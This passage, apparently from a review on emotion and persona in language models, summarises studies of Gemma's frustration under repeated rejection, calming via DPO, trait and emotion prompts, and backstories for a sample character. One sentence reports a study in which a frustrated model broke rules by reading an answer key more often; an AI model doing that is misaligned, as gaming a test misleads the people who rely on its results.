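That reply comes from *Gemma Needs Help*, in which Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tried to provoke distress in nine models by giving them tasks and rejecting every answer. The models included Gemini, which powers Google's chat app, and Gemma, a related family whose parameters Google publishes.

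Most of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution. In one, the model had to make 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without using 150 as an intermediate result, and was told that a valid answer existed. After each attempt, the user wrote something like "No, that's not right. Try again." In some of these conversations, the user was also aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic. Other conversations began with an easy question, such as the capital of France, or with a request from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The conversations lasted three to eight turns and produced 4,000 replies per model.

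An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, picked out the most negative quotation in each reply and rated it from 0 to 10:

| Score | Meaning | Example given to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No negative emotion | None |
| 1–2 | Slight | "i am confused" |
| 3–4 | Moderate | "this is crazy, i give up" |
| 5–6 | Strong | "i am going insane" |
| 7–8 | Very strong | "what the hell is going on, this is ridiculous" |
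| 9–10 | Extreme | "i am going insane", repeated four times |

Only explicit emotional language counted, so a reply that tried 20 approaches in a level tone would score 0. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, rescored 260 replies. Its scores correlated with the first judge's at 0.79, and 78% were within a point of them. Scoring only the worst sentence favours short replies. Some scores were also odd, such as a 5 for a reply about screen fonts containing the phrase "unbearable text mode".

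Errors like that can't explain the differences between models. In the eight-turn puzzle conversations, the judge scored over 70% of Gemma 3 27B's runs at 5 or more, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. One reply that scored 6 reads, "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." Another, which scored 10, breaks down into capitals, half-sentences and 32 crying emojis. Gemini 2.5 Flash apologised more and more strongly but stayed coherent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally wrote "ugh" or "argh", and GPT-5.2 remained almost entirely technical.

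Soligo and colleagues then changed parts of the conversation to find what caused the rise. When the user wrote "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejecting the answer, Gemma's average score on the puzzles stayed at about 1.7, so being stuck alone did not cause the rise. When they kept the rejections but replaced Gemma's earlier replies with a placeholder, its average rose only from 1.7 to 3.4. By the fifth turn, about 14% of those replies scored 5 or more, compared with about 80% when the earlier replies were visible. Much of the frustration therefore came from Gemma continuing its own frustrated text. A mood can build up this way without any persona, so a mood that deepens over a long chat with Denise may not come from her backstory.

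### Where Gemma's frustration came from

To see whether pre-training or post-training was responsible, Soligo and colleagues compared the pre-trained and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, three model families with public parameters. Pre-trained models aren't built to answer chat messages, so the researchers gave each model the opening of a reply and scored how it continued. The openings came from replies in which Gemma expressed frustration, which Claude had paraphrased to remove Gemma's style.

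The pre-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo behaved similarly, but post-training increased frustration in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Given a neutral opening of only 20 tokens, post-trained Gemma expressed strong frustration in 6% of its continuations, compared with 2% for pre-trained Gemma and 0% for post-trained Qwen and OLMo. Google has not published the training data, so nobody outside the company can say which part of it had this effect. Post-training can also change how strongly a model represents different emotions internally.

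The researchers tried to calm Gemma by putting reassurance before the puzzle, including "You're naturally calm and centered when working through problems", and adding encouragement to each rejection. In three-turn conversations, this lowered the average score from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. Models outside the Gemma and Gemini families all had a smaller share of such replies, even without reassurance.

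Additional training worked far better. Soligo and colleagues paired 280 frustrated replies to number puzzles with calm replies to the same puzzles. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair, here the calm one, more likely relative to the other. After one pass through the pairs, the share of replies scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%. The improvement extended to factual questions and everyday requests, although the pairs contained only puzzles. Scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding did not fall. Ordinary fine-tuning on 650 calm replies alone did not help.

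The retrained model was good at staying calm but worse at calming down. When the researchers had it continue extremely frustrated replies, 38% of the continuations still scored 5 or more. They also doubt that a score near zero is always the right goal, since some irritation at a hostile user may be appropriate.

Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect in the same model. In *Gemma Gets Help* (2026), which used a different judge for scoring, the average on maths puzzles rose from about 1 to 8.01 over 20 turns. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, found that plain rejection raised several indicators of frustration and made the model more likely to break rules. For example, the model read an answer key 38 percentage points more often.

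### Newer models

Gemma 4, the successor to Google's Gemma 3 family of open models, is much calmer. In *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, Dhoot and Shah (2026) subjected it to the same kind of rejection. Its frustration still rose from turn to turn and was slightly worse than that of other companies' models, but it stayed far below Gemma 3's. They then rewrote the first six replies in a conversation to sound frustrated. Gemma 3 continued in that tone, while Gemma 4's frustration dropped sharply in its next replies. Dhoot and Shah found no clear reason for the difference between the two models.

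They also scored Gemma 4's written reasoning separately from the reply the user sees. The replies grew more frustrated while the reasoning stayed analytical, although the uncertainty was large. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, frustration rose in both together. Pooling reasoning and reply into one score could therefore make Gemma 4 look calmer than it would seem to a user.

Anthropic's assessments of its 2026 models describe a fairly flat emotional baseline. Anthropic called Claude Sonnet 5's tone in post-training and deployment roughly neutral, but noted slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. It reported a tone between neutral and mildly positive for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, describes a similar tone and attributes almost all the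 negative emotion in deployment to task failure. This agrees with the Gemma experiments about when a baseline turns negative, though Anthropic's descriptions are too broad to convert into scores on the 0-to-10 frustration scale.

### One character on two models

If baselines differ this much, the same persona prompt can seem powerful on one model and weak on another. Suppose that a gloomy version of Denise scores −0.3 for valence on two models, and a cheerful version scores +0.7 on both. One model is cheerful by default and the other neutral. In these invented figures, the characters sound the same on both models, but their measured effects differ:

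| Prompt | Cheerful model | Neutral model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Gloomy Denise | −0.3 (change of −0.9) | −0.3 (change of −0.3) |
| Cheerful Denise | +0.7 (change of +0.1) | +0.7 (change of +0.7) |

The cheerful prompt would have the larger effect on the neutral model, but someone who tested only the cheerful model would conclude that gloomy prompts have a strong effect and cheerful ones have almost none.

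The same thing can happen within one conversation. Without a persona, Gemma 3 27B averages 1.5 for frustration on the first turn and 5.5 on the eighth. If a version of Denise scored a steady 3 through the same eight rejections, her measured effect would go from +1.5 to −2.5. The prompt would seem to make the model more irritable at first and calmer by the end, although Denise's tone had not changed.

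The reassurance experiment suggests that a model's own emotional habits may persist under a persona, whereas both examples assume that the persona fixes the emotional level and hides those habits. Telling Gemma that it was naturally calm, which is close to a trait instruction, lowered the average by more than two points, but Gemma's habit still appeared in one reply in ten. The same sentence could have had almost no measurable effect on a model that already scores close to zero, because the scale doesn't go below zero.

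Running one character on several models with different baselines would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the scores converge, the prompt sets the level. If they stay as far apart as they were without the prompt, it shifts each model by a similar amount. In either case, researchers need to publish the persona and baseline scores along with the difference, and to measure the baseline again whenever the model changes. A developer who moved Denise from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 without changing her prompt might find her much calmer under criticism solely because the new model has a different baseline.

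## How far do personality and emotion instructions change the tone?

A developer who finds the default assistant too calm for Denise can add a line such as "You are anxious and easily upset." Trait instructions like this change how most models come across, but some traits show much more clearly than others. Naming the emotion directly also works, although the replies tend to express it more mildly than instructed.

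### Anxiety shows more clearly than kindness

*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* has the clearest comparison with a model that gets no trait instruction. Moe Nagao and colleagues had pairs of GPT-5.2 agents hold ten-turn conversations. One agent in each pair got either no trait instruction or a sentence describing a high level of one Big Five trait, such as "You are anxious, self-pitying, tense, touchy, unstable, and worrying" for neuroticism. That agent played a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there. Its prompt also asked for emotional speech, asked for rational speech or left the style open.

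For each of the 54 combinations, the researchers generated 20 conversations in English and 20 in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the agent's apparent personality from 1 to 5. The table gives the effect sizes for English as omega squared (ω²), which estimates the share of the variation in ratings that each factor explains by itself. The rest comes from interactions between factors and from chance.

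| Rated trait | Trait instruction | Role | Expressive style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Extraversion | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The neuroticism instruction had by far the largest effect. Among the chat partners, every agent with that instruction got the maximum rating of 5, even when the prompt also asked for rational speech. Asking for rational speech may have had some calming effect that the scale could not show, but the anxiety was unmistakable in all 60 conversations.

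Telling the agent that it was "appreciative, forgiving, generous, kind, and sympathetic" did much less, probably partly because the default assistant is already kind. That can't fully explain it, because asking for emotional speech did raise the agreeableness rating. That request also made agents with no trait instruction seem less emotionally stable, especially in English. A developer who only wants Denise to show more feeling may therefore make her seem more neurotic.

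These ratings measure personality, and a judge could infer neuroticism from something other than emotional language, such as repeated requests for reassurance. They are also less reliable for some traits than others. When o3-mini rated the English conversations again, its scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness, so noisy ratings may have hidden part of the kindness instruction's effect.

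### Warm and hostile characters

Nagao and colleagues tested only high levels of each trait. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Bin Han, Deuksin Kwon and Jonathan Gratch compared high and low levels in four settings. The agent answered casual questions, demanded a refund from a seller, agreed with a partner on which artworks to save from a museum fire, or comforted someone who had failed an exam.

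Agreeableness made the largest difference to emotional wording. Agents with the high-agreeableness prompt ("kind, cooperative, compassionate, warm, trusting, empathetic") scored 10.3 for positive-emotion words on LIWC in the casual conversation. Those with the low-agreeableness prompt ("critical, argumentative, harsh, cold, suspicious, hostile") scored 4.6. Prompts that named no feeling also changed emotional wording. Agents described as careless, disorganized and lazy scored 3.9 for negative-emotion words, and organized, reliable ones scored 2.9.

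The gap of 5.7 doesn't show which agreeableness prompt moved the model further from its default, because the only agent without a personality prompt was the conversation partner. In the refund dispute, for example, that agent played the seller, while the agent with the personality played the buyer. Most of the gap would have come from the hostile prompt if an unprompted buyer had scored 9, but from the warm prompt if it had scored 5.

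Other evidence suggests that the hostile prompt had a larger effect. Nagao and colleagues found only a modest effect when they asked for high agreeableness. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), models rated emotional scenarios on 17 dimensions of appraisal (how someone judges a situation), first with no personality and then with high and low levels of each Big Five trait. Personality changed every model's ratings, and low levels changed them more than high levels did. The experiment measured judgements about scenarios and not the tone of replies, but it included the no-personality baseline that Han and colleagues lacked.

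The LIWC scores are suspiciously uniform across the four settings. Positive-emotion words stayed between 10.3 and 10.4 for warm agents and between 4.6 and 4.7 for hostile ones, even though an LLM judge rated the refund dispute as unpleasant and the casual conversation as pleasant and lively. It would be strange for a buyer in a dispute to use positive words as often as someone talking about hobbies, and the paper doesn't explain why the scores are so similar. They are decent evidence that the two prompts produce different wording, but weak evidence of how large the difference would be in a particular conversation.

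The "high" and "low" columns in the neuroticism results appear to be swapped. The appendix defines high neuroticism as "anxious, moody, insecure, self-conscious, vulnerable, easily stressed". But agents in the "high" column scored lower for negative-emotion words than those in the "low" column (2.5 against 4.3) and said "I" less often. They also reached agreement in 90% of the artwork discussions, compared with 30% for the "low" agents. The paper's discussion describes the opposite, with highly neurotic agents less positive in tone and less willing to compromise.

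These columns may show emotional stability, the reverse of neuroticism. Nagao and colleagues report making that conversion for their charts by subtracting each neuroticism score from 6. But in the refund dispute, the "high" agents reached agreement in 0% of cases and the "low" agents in 10%, which fits the original labels. That difference may come from a single conversation, since every agreement rate in the paper is a multiple of 10%. Without a correction or the underlying data, the word counts for neuroticism aren't usable evidence in either direction.

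### The same scene with two temperaments

*How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents* (Durupinar, 2026) simulated crowds in which a language model controlled each person's emotions. Durupinar first tested single responses. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played either an emotionally stable character or a neurotic one, with the other four personality traits at average levels. It received a description of a few people nearby, who were calm, alarmed, joyful or angry, and returned the character's new valence as a number from −1 to +1. The table shows averages over 40 runs.

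| People nearby | Stable character | Neurotic character | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.08 | −0.13 | 0.21 |
| Alarmed | −0.20 | −0.60 | 0.40 |
| Joyful | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.38 |
| Angry | −0.10 | −0.40 | 0.30 |

The neurotic character scored lower in every scene and found even the celebration slightly unpleasant. In its reasons, the model treated the crowd's high energy as faintly threatening. Repeated runs were almost identical, so they add little evidence beyond the four scenes.

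When Durupinar deleted the personality text, all the gaps fell below 0.01. This had to happen, because the text was the only difference between the two prompts. The result confirms that nothing else separated the two conditions, but it doesn't measure the effect of personality against a baseline.

Without any personality, the response to the alarmed crowd was still strongly negative, so the scene was enough to make the emotion unpleasant, and the trait changed how unpleasant it was. In the calm and joyful scenes, the trait determined whether the emotion was pleasant. A worried reply from Denise is therefore poor evidence that her trait instruction is working if the user has told her about a burglary, but much better evidence if the news was a promotion.

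The valence in this experiment is a number the model reported, and it didn't always match the behaviour the model chose. In another test, Durupinar set the character's internal state and asked the model to choose the character's outward behaviour in a harmless scene. When panicked, the neurotic character frowned and moved in an agitated way in all 40 runs, while the stable one kept a neutral face. When elated, both kept a neutral face. A character can therefore be assigned a strong emotion and show none of it, so the gaps in reported valence may not carry over to the tone of written replies.

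Personality effects don't carry over to every model either. The average gap in valence between neurotic and stable characters was 0.32 for both Gemini and Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini did respond to the alarmed crowd, with a valence of −0.49. But its neurotic and stable characters differed clearly only in the angry scene, and by at most 0.01 in the calm, alarmed and joyful ones.

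Durupinar then ran both models in a simulated line of 26 people, four of whom began in a panic. Panic spread in every Gemini run and in none of the 20 GPT-4o-mini runs, where even the original four soon showed almost no outward alarm. Moving a character to another model can therefore weaken a trait's effect as well as change the baseline.

Traits can also affect which unpleasant emotion a character shows. In a crowd at a narrow gate with four angry provocateurs, characters with average personalities showed fear in 45% of their responses and anger in 14%. A more disagreeable crowd showed fear in 18% and anger in 54%. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so valence and arousal scores would have shown little of this difference. The disagreeable crowd was also less neurotic, so low agreeableness may not be the only cause.

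### Asking for the emotion itself

An emotion instruction specifies which emotion to express, while a trait instruction leaves the model to choose one that fits the moment. In *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, Kerstin Sahler and Sophie Jentzsch of the German Aerospace Center asked gpt-3.5-turbo, now an old model, 80 questions. With only the generic assistant instruction, a classifier labelled 55 replies neutral, 23 joyful, one angry and one fearful. Almost all the replies to factual questions were neutral, while about half of those to open questions were joyful.

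The researchers then asked for each of Ekman's six emotions, with instructions such as "Answer the following question expressing disgust." They scored the 480 replies using weighted F1, which compares the requested emotions with the classifier's labels. It penalises both missed emotions and wrong labels, and a perfect match scores 1. The plain instruction scored 0.738.

Adding a persona barely helped. The best one, a man named Paul, raised the score to 0.739, a gain equivalent to about half a reply in 480. The other personas, including a person experiencing the emotion and an expert in expressing emotions, lowered it. Examples changed the score much more. Six examples, one for each emotion, raised it to 0.785 when one human author wrote them and lowered it to 0.645 when another did. The personas were all very short, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from a full life history.

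The emotional replies were also slightly less useful. The model sometimes expressed an emotion by not answering the question, for example by saying it was sad that it didn't know the chemical formula for table salt. This would be acceptable from Denise but not from a customer service assistant.

Emotion instructions can also be numerical. Ishikawa and Yoshino (2025), in *AI with Emotions*, gave nine models a valence and an arousal value and asked ten open questions, such as "What does freedom mean to you?" The values came from 12 evenly spaced points on a circle, with valence on one axis and arousal on the other. A classifier labelled each reply, and the researchers placed its label on the same circle. They then compared the requested point (V₁, A₁) with the measured point (V₂, A₂) using cosine similarity:

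> similarity = V₁V₂ + A₁A₂

The result is 1 if the two points coincide, 0 if they are a quarter-circle apart and −1 if they are opposite. The averages ranged from 0.147 for GPT-3.5 turbo to 0.542 for GPT-4. A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an error of 60 degrees, which is enough to confuse joy with excitement. Some of the error comes from the classifier, which scored only 0.680 on human comments already labelled by people. Describing the emotion in words worked about as well as giving numbers. Five models did better with words and four with numbers. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be more accurate.

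The measure also can't show whether Denise sounds sad enough when the prompt asks for sadness, only whether she sounds sad.

### Why strong emotions come out mild

In *Don't Get Too Excited*, Fazzi, Hinge and colleagues (2025) looked at the strength of the emotions models expressed as well as their direction. They gave 12 open models a name, age, gender and nationality, along with an emotion such as "very negative (unpleasant)" and a level of excitement. The replies tended to be more pleasant and less excited than instructed. In longer conversations between two agents, characters assigned a negative emotion were often more than two steps too pleasant on a five-step scale.

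Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, measured this flattening more precisely. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow numerical emotion targets, then raised the requested valence from −1 to +1 and measured the valence of the replies. The slope of the resulting line, which they call the gain, is:

> gain = change in measured emotion / change in requested emotion

A gain of 1 means the reply changes as much as the request, and a gain of 0 means the request has no effect. The model's gain was 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal. If a developer lowered Denise's target valence by 0.5, her measured valence would fall by only about 0.13.

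The requested and measured valence still correlated at 0.94. Correlation shows whether measured valence rises with requested valence, and it stays high even if every reply is close to neutral. If a study reports only correlations, a model could therefore appear to follow emotion instructions very well even though its happiest and saddest replies are not far apart.

The likely cause is how the model learned to follow the targets. It generated several replies to each training prompt, and was then trained with DPO to prefer those closest to the requested emotion. The replies were rarely extreme, so even the best match for a target of +1 was usually mild. When Kim and Khalid used more extreme targets and generated a larger and more varied set of replies, the gain for valence rose to 0.40, but the gain for arousal barely changed because very agitated replies remained rare.

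No human readers checked these scores. The scoring tools were also trained on mostly neutral sentences, so they may underestimate strong emotion. Even so, the examples suggest a real difference in tone. When asked for a positive reaction to news about autism research, the original model wrote of "a very encouraging development", while the improved one used the word "thrilled".

GPT-5.2 could have received its maximum neuroticism ratings even with mild wording, because a judge may give a 5 to a character who worries in every reply but never very intensely. GPT-5.2 is also a much stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B and may follow emotion instructions more fully. A developer who wants Denise to be distressed, and not just recognisably anxious, should measure the intensity of her distress separately from how recognisable her anxiety is.

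### Inconsistent or adaptable?

The emotional tone changed across the four settings that Han and colleagues tested, even though the personality prompts stayed the same. The refund dispute was unpleasant and fairly tense, while the conversation about the failed exam was warm and calm. People's moods also change with the situation, so a developer doesn't have to see this as a failure to keep a character consistent.

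Han and colleagues favour the comparison with people and base it on Whole Trait Theory, which the psychologists William Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme developed. The theory treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states around a typical level. An anxious person has calm moments, but fewer than other people. According to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), Fleeson found that Big Five behaviour often varies more within one person than between people. Stable differences between people typically accounted for 20% to 40% of the variation.

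*Personas Are Not People* (2026) expresses a similar idea as an equation:

> Y = τ + s(X) + ε

Here Y is the behaviour, τ (tau) is the person's stable level, s(X) is the effect of the situation X, and ε (epsilon) is noise. If Denise's tone changes unpredictably when the situation stays the same, the noise is large and she is inconsistent. If it changes in the same way each time the situation changes, she is responding to the situation.

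Han and colleagues argue that the changes they saw were systematic, which makes pure noise unlikely. But the equation assumes that everyone responds to a situation in the same way, and a default assistant would probably also sound less cheerful in a refund dispute than in small talk. The changes could therefore come from how the model writes about disputes in general and have little to do with the character. *Personas Are Not People* adds a term to the equation for how a particular person responds to a particular context. Showing that a model has something like this would require running the same settings with no personality prompt, which Han and colleagues didn't do.

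Other evidence counts against the human comparison. *Personas Are Not People* describes an analysis of Reddit posts in which 72% to 74% of the variation in 26 traits was within individuals, although that figure includes measurement noise. The analysis calls models with persona prompts "state-blind" because they did not track such changes. *PTCBENCH* (2026) noted that researchers had no systematic benchmark for comparing shifts in models' personalities with those in people's.

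In all four of Durupinar's scenes, the neurotic character was lower in valence than the stable one, and valence changed with the scene for both. About 47% of the variation among the eight averages in the table is between the two characters, and 53% is between scenes within each character. This is closer to the human pattern than a fixed mood would be, but the figures depend heavily on the choice of two very different characters and four particular scenes.

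The anxious chat partners in the GPT-5.2 study got the highest possible neuroticism rating in all 60 conversations. This may be too consistent, since an anxious person would probably have had a few calm conversations. With a trait as easy to trigger as neuroticism, developers may find it harder to get a character to relax than to keep her anxious.

A direct test would run an anxious Denise, a calm Denise and the default assistant in the same settings several times. If repeated runs of one setting differed as much as runs of different settings, the character would be inconsistent. If all three versions changed by the same amount between settings, the model would be adapting to the situation regardless of character. If the anxious Denise became much more upset than the others in a refund dispute but sounded almost like them in small talk, her personality would be affecting how she adapts.

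## What does a backstory add to a list of traits?

If the prompt says only that Denise is anxious, the model has to invent a cause when a user asks what is wrong, and it may invent a different one next time. The 150-word backstory provides a cause, which is that Colin died on a shift he had swapped with her. There are good reasons to expect such a history to affect a character's emotions differently from a list of adjectives. But nearly all the tests of backstories so far have measured something other than emotion, such as survey answers or how well a character stays in role.

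### Events, voice and reasons

An event in a backstory matters most when the conversation is about something similar, whereas an adjective applies to every topic. "Anxious and easily upset" should make Denise fret about a promotion, a spreadsheet or the weather. The swapped shift should make little difference when a user asks about bus times, but a lot when a user mentions asking a colleague to cover for them. Any guilt in that reply would come from the event, because the backstory never says that Denise feels guilty. A backstory could therefore change a few replies a lot while barely changing the average tone, and a study that averaged over everyday questions would mostly miss this.

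Events also affect the form an emotion takes. *MemoryForge* (Tang and Guo, 2026) compares two cautious people, one defrauded by a friend and the other raised in a risk-averse family. The first would probably react more sharply to a friend who asked for a loan.

A first-person backstory also gives the model a voice to continue. Denise's backstory does little of this, since it addresses her as "you" and summarises her life in plain sentences. Rewriting one of those sentences as "Nine days I lasted in that flat" would keep the fact and add a tone.

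*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for backstories on the psychologist Dan McAdams's theory of narrative identity. According to this theory, people make sense of their lives through a story that connects past events with present beliefs and future goals, and the self is built out of that story. A list of traits lacks these connections. But the theory is about people, so experiments are needed to test whether a story affects a model's replies more than a list does.

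### Backstories for survey respondents

The first large experiments with backstories were about opinion polls. Moon and colleagues wanted a model to answer surveys as a varied population would. Their method, Anthology, has four steps:

1. A pre-trained model receives the prompt "Tell me about yourself" and writes a first-person life story. The researchers collected about 10,000 of these.
2. With one story placed before the questions, the model answers a demographic survey several times. This gives a probability for each answer, because a story about childhood hunger may not mention the narrator's education.
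3. Software matches the stories to real survey respondents with similar demographics.
4. The researchers add the respondent's demographics to the matched story and ask the model the survey questions.

The match between respondent i and story j has a weight, which is the product of the probabilities that the story's narrator shares each of the respondent's k demographic traits:

> w(i, j) = P(trait 1 matches) × P(trait 2 matches) × … × P(trait k matches)

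If the respondent is a woman over 65, and the model's answers give a story's narrator a 0.9 probability of being a woman and 0.6 of being over 65, the weight is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. One version of the method uses each story once and maximises the total weight. The other gives each respondent the story with the highest weight, even if another respondent already has it.

On three Pew Research Center surveys, Anthology matched the spread of human answers up to 18% better than earlier methods, and its answers were up to 27% more consistent. Because of the fourth step, these results compare a story plus a list with a list alone, which is close to what Denise's developer wants to know. But the list contained facts such as age and income, not personality traits, and the model chose from multiple-choice answers such as "somewhat bad for society".

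Kang and colleagues replaced the single opening question with an interview. A pre-trained model answers a fixed set of open-ended questions from an oral history project, given all its earlier answers. A second model checks each answer and rejects it if it contradicts the story so far or contains stray text, such as computer code. It doesn't reject answers for their mood or opinions, so bleak ones can stay. The stories averaged 2,500 tokens, and many reached 5,000, ten times the average in Anthology.

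The researchers then asked the simulated people how moral or intelligent Democrats and Republicans are, and how they thought the other side saw them. The answers matched human ones up to 87% better than those from earlier methods, and both the length and the consistency of the stories contributed. Hostility to a political party is closer to emotion than an opinion about food science, but a character could rate Republicans as immoral and still discuss them calmly. Neither Anthology nor its successor measured emotion in dialogue.

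Both methods also relied on pre-trained models. Moon and colleagues reported in 2024 that chat models wrote short, evasive backstories and, when given a backstory, took only positive and helpful actions. Newer chat models can write long life stories with a wide range of feeling.

### Traits turned into life stories

The best evidence of that range is in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, which started from the questionnaire answers of 290 real people. The main questionnaire, HEXACO, measures six personality traits, including Emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety, sentimentality and the need for support.

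Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a persona prompt from each person's scores. Given that prompt, GPT-4.1 answered a 24-part interview about the chapters, key scenes and challenges of the character's life. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read only the interview and filled in the personality questionnaire for the character.

The scores Sonnet recovered had an average correlation of 0.750 with the real people's scores. When people retook a longer version of the questionnaire after about two weeks, their new scores had a typical correlation of 0.887 with their earlier ones. When Sonnet scored the persona prompts directly, the correlation was 0.882, so some information about the personality was lost when the description became a story. A developer who only wants Denise to be anxious should probably tell the model so rather than rely on a story to imply it.

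The emotion in the stories also varied with the person's Emotionality score. Three language models rated each of the 24 parts, and the score correlated at 0.744 with how vulnerable the narrator seemed and at 0.576 with emotional intensity. Higher scores went with somewhat lower average valence (−0.231) and, slightly more strongly, with larger swings in valence between parts of the story (0.303). People with higher scores also varied more in valence between real conversations, but that correlation was weaker (0.170).

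The stories were also sorted automatically by topic. When asked about a challenge in their lives, narrators with higher Emotionality tended to describe a continuing struggle, with phrases such as "a knot in my chest", while those with lower Emotionality tended to look back on a problem they had resolved. This suggests that Denise's tone could be adjusted without changing any facts, by presenting Colin's death in her backstory as something she has come to terms with or as something she still can't talk about.

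However, the prompt for each story already described the character's personality and typical emotions. The study therefore shows that a trait description can shape the emotion in a life story, but not whether the story adds any emotion beyond the description. Testing that would require giving the finished stories to a model as backstories and comparing its conversations with those it has under the original descriptions.

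The researchers also tested the models with no personality in the prompt. On the questionnaire, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast rated themselves between 1.0 and 1.3 out of 5 for Emotionality, compared with a human average of 3.29. When the same models told a life story, still without an assigned personality, Sonnet read the stories and gave scores 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than the models' self-ratings. Telling a life story may bring out emotion by itself, but some of the rise could come from using Sonnet's ratings of a text instead of self-ratings.

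Even in the stories, the models remained well below the human average. The researchers attribute this to post-training, which rewards calm and helpful replies. That is plausible, but they didn't test the pre-trained versions of these models, so they can't rule out other causes. A developer who asks a chat model to write a backstory without specifying a personality will probably get an unusually calm narrator.

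### The tone of machine-written lives

Machine-written characters also tend to be cheerful. For *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six open models produce about a million personas with varying amounts of machine-written detail. The simplest personas contained only census data such as age, sex, race and state. The second level added facts such as income and occupation from fixed lists, and the third added open-ended attributes such as political views and hobbies. At the highest level, the model wrote a free description of the person.

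The researchers scored the personas with TextBlob, which estimates how positive and how subjective a text is from the words in it. Both scores rose as the models added detail. In the free descriptions, words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common, while words for hardship were absent.

Part of this rise was inevitable, since a row of census data contains almost no emotional words. A fairer comparison would use life stories written by real people. But a longer neutral description needn't be happier, and format alone doesn't easily explain the lack of hardship. If a developer asked one of these models to expand "Denise Harker, 54, bus driver" into a backstory, it might well include a close family and a proud career, and leave out anyone like Colin.

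This slant may carry over into what the characters say. In a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election with Llama 3.1 70B, the census-only personas came closest to the real result, while those with free-form descriptions voted Democratic in every state. More detailed personas were also more likely to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues suggest that the positive, emotional descriptions helped cause these shifts. But the extra detail also included political views and lifestyles, which could have caused the shifts regardless of tone.

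The 2025 study *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* compared the answers of generated personas directly with those of real people. The personas used words such as "harmony" and "freedom" more often than people did, and words such as "violence" and "corruption" less often. The more positive wording could come from the personas, the model that answers for them, or both.

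Machine-written stories can also resemble one another. In *Synonymix* (2026), the life stories had different facts but very similar structure and style, and several narrators mentioned a fluorescent lamp and a kitchen floor. Asking the model for less likely stories didn't solve this. If many backstories have the same voice, some of the emotional tone a backstory adds will come from the model that wrote it, whatever happened to the character.

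*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), however, found that more detailed and realistic profiles brought the overall distribution of simulated personalities closer to a human population's. This can be consistent with the cheerful personas if realism matters more than length. A developer who wants grief in a backstory should write it in, or at least check that the model has included it.

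In *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation*, Jun and Lee (2025) found that models contradicted characters' profiles more often when the profiles were negative than when they were positive. They sorted short persona sentences into positive, negative and neutral ones, combined them into profiles, and had four small models write conversations between pairs of characters. Depending on the model, 10% to 15% of the comparisons between profile and dialogue showed a contradiction when both characters had negative profiles, compared with 6% to 10% when both had positive profiles.

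Jun and Lee conclude that the models overused negative facts and left out positive ones that didn't suit the conversation. Denise might similarly mention her brother too often and get details about him wrong. But the negative facts included ones as mild as "I don't eat green eggs", so the result may not apply to a bereavement. The models also usually wrote both sides of a conversation at once, which no live chat product does.

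In a second experiment, each character had a single persona sentence. Strongly positive sentences led to the most consistent and coherent dialogue, followed by strongly negative ones and then neutral ones. An emotionally charged fact may give the model more to write about. The study scored the quality of the dialogue, not its emotion, so it can't show whether the characters with negative facts sounded sadder.

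### Adding and removing life events

If a backstory works because of its events, removing them should change the character. Tang and Guo come close to testing this with MemoryForge, which builds a lifetime of memories from a brief description such as "a 35-year-old scientist in New York". A language model first writes a plausible background and a list of milestones, events that would have led to that identity. It then divides the life into periods and writes three kinds of memory: summaries of whole periods, accounts of recurring events, and detailed scenes. During a conversation, the software retrieves the memories relevant to what is being discussed, so a question about work needn't bring up a childhood illness.

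Their experiments also compare a brief description with an Anthology-style story that a model expanded from it. Judges scored the characters from 1 to 5 on PersonaGym, a role-play test with 10,000 questions:

| Prompt | GPT-5.4-Mini | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| Expanded first-person story | 4.35 | 4.62 |
| MemoryForge memories | 4.61 | 4.71 |

On GPT-5.4-Mini, most of the story's advantage came from the score for "linguistic habits", which measures whether the character talks as such a person would. That score rose from 2.27 to 3.03, which supports the idea that a story gives the character a way of speaking. Consistency with the description fell slightly on both models.

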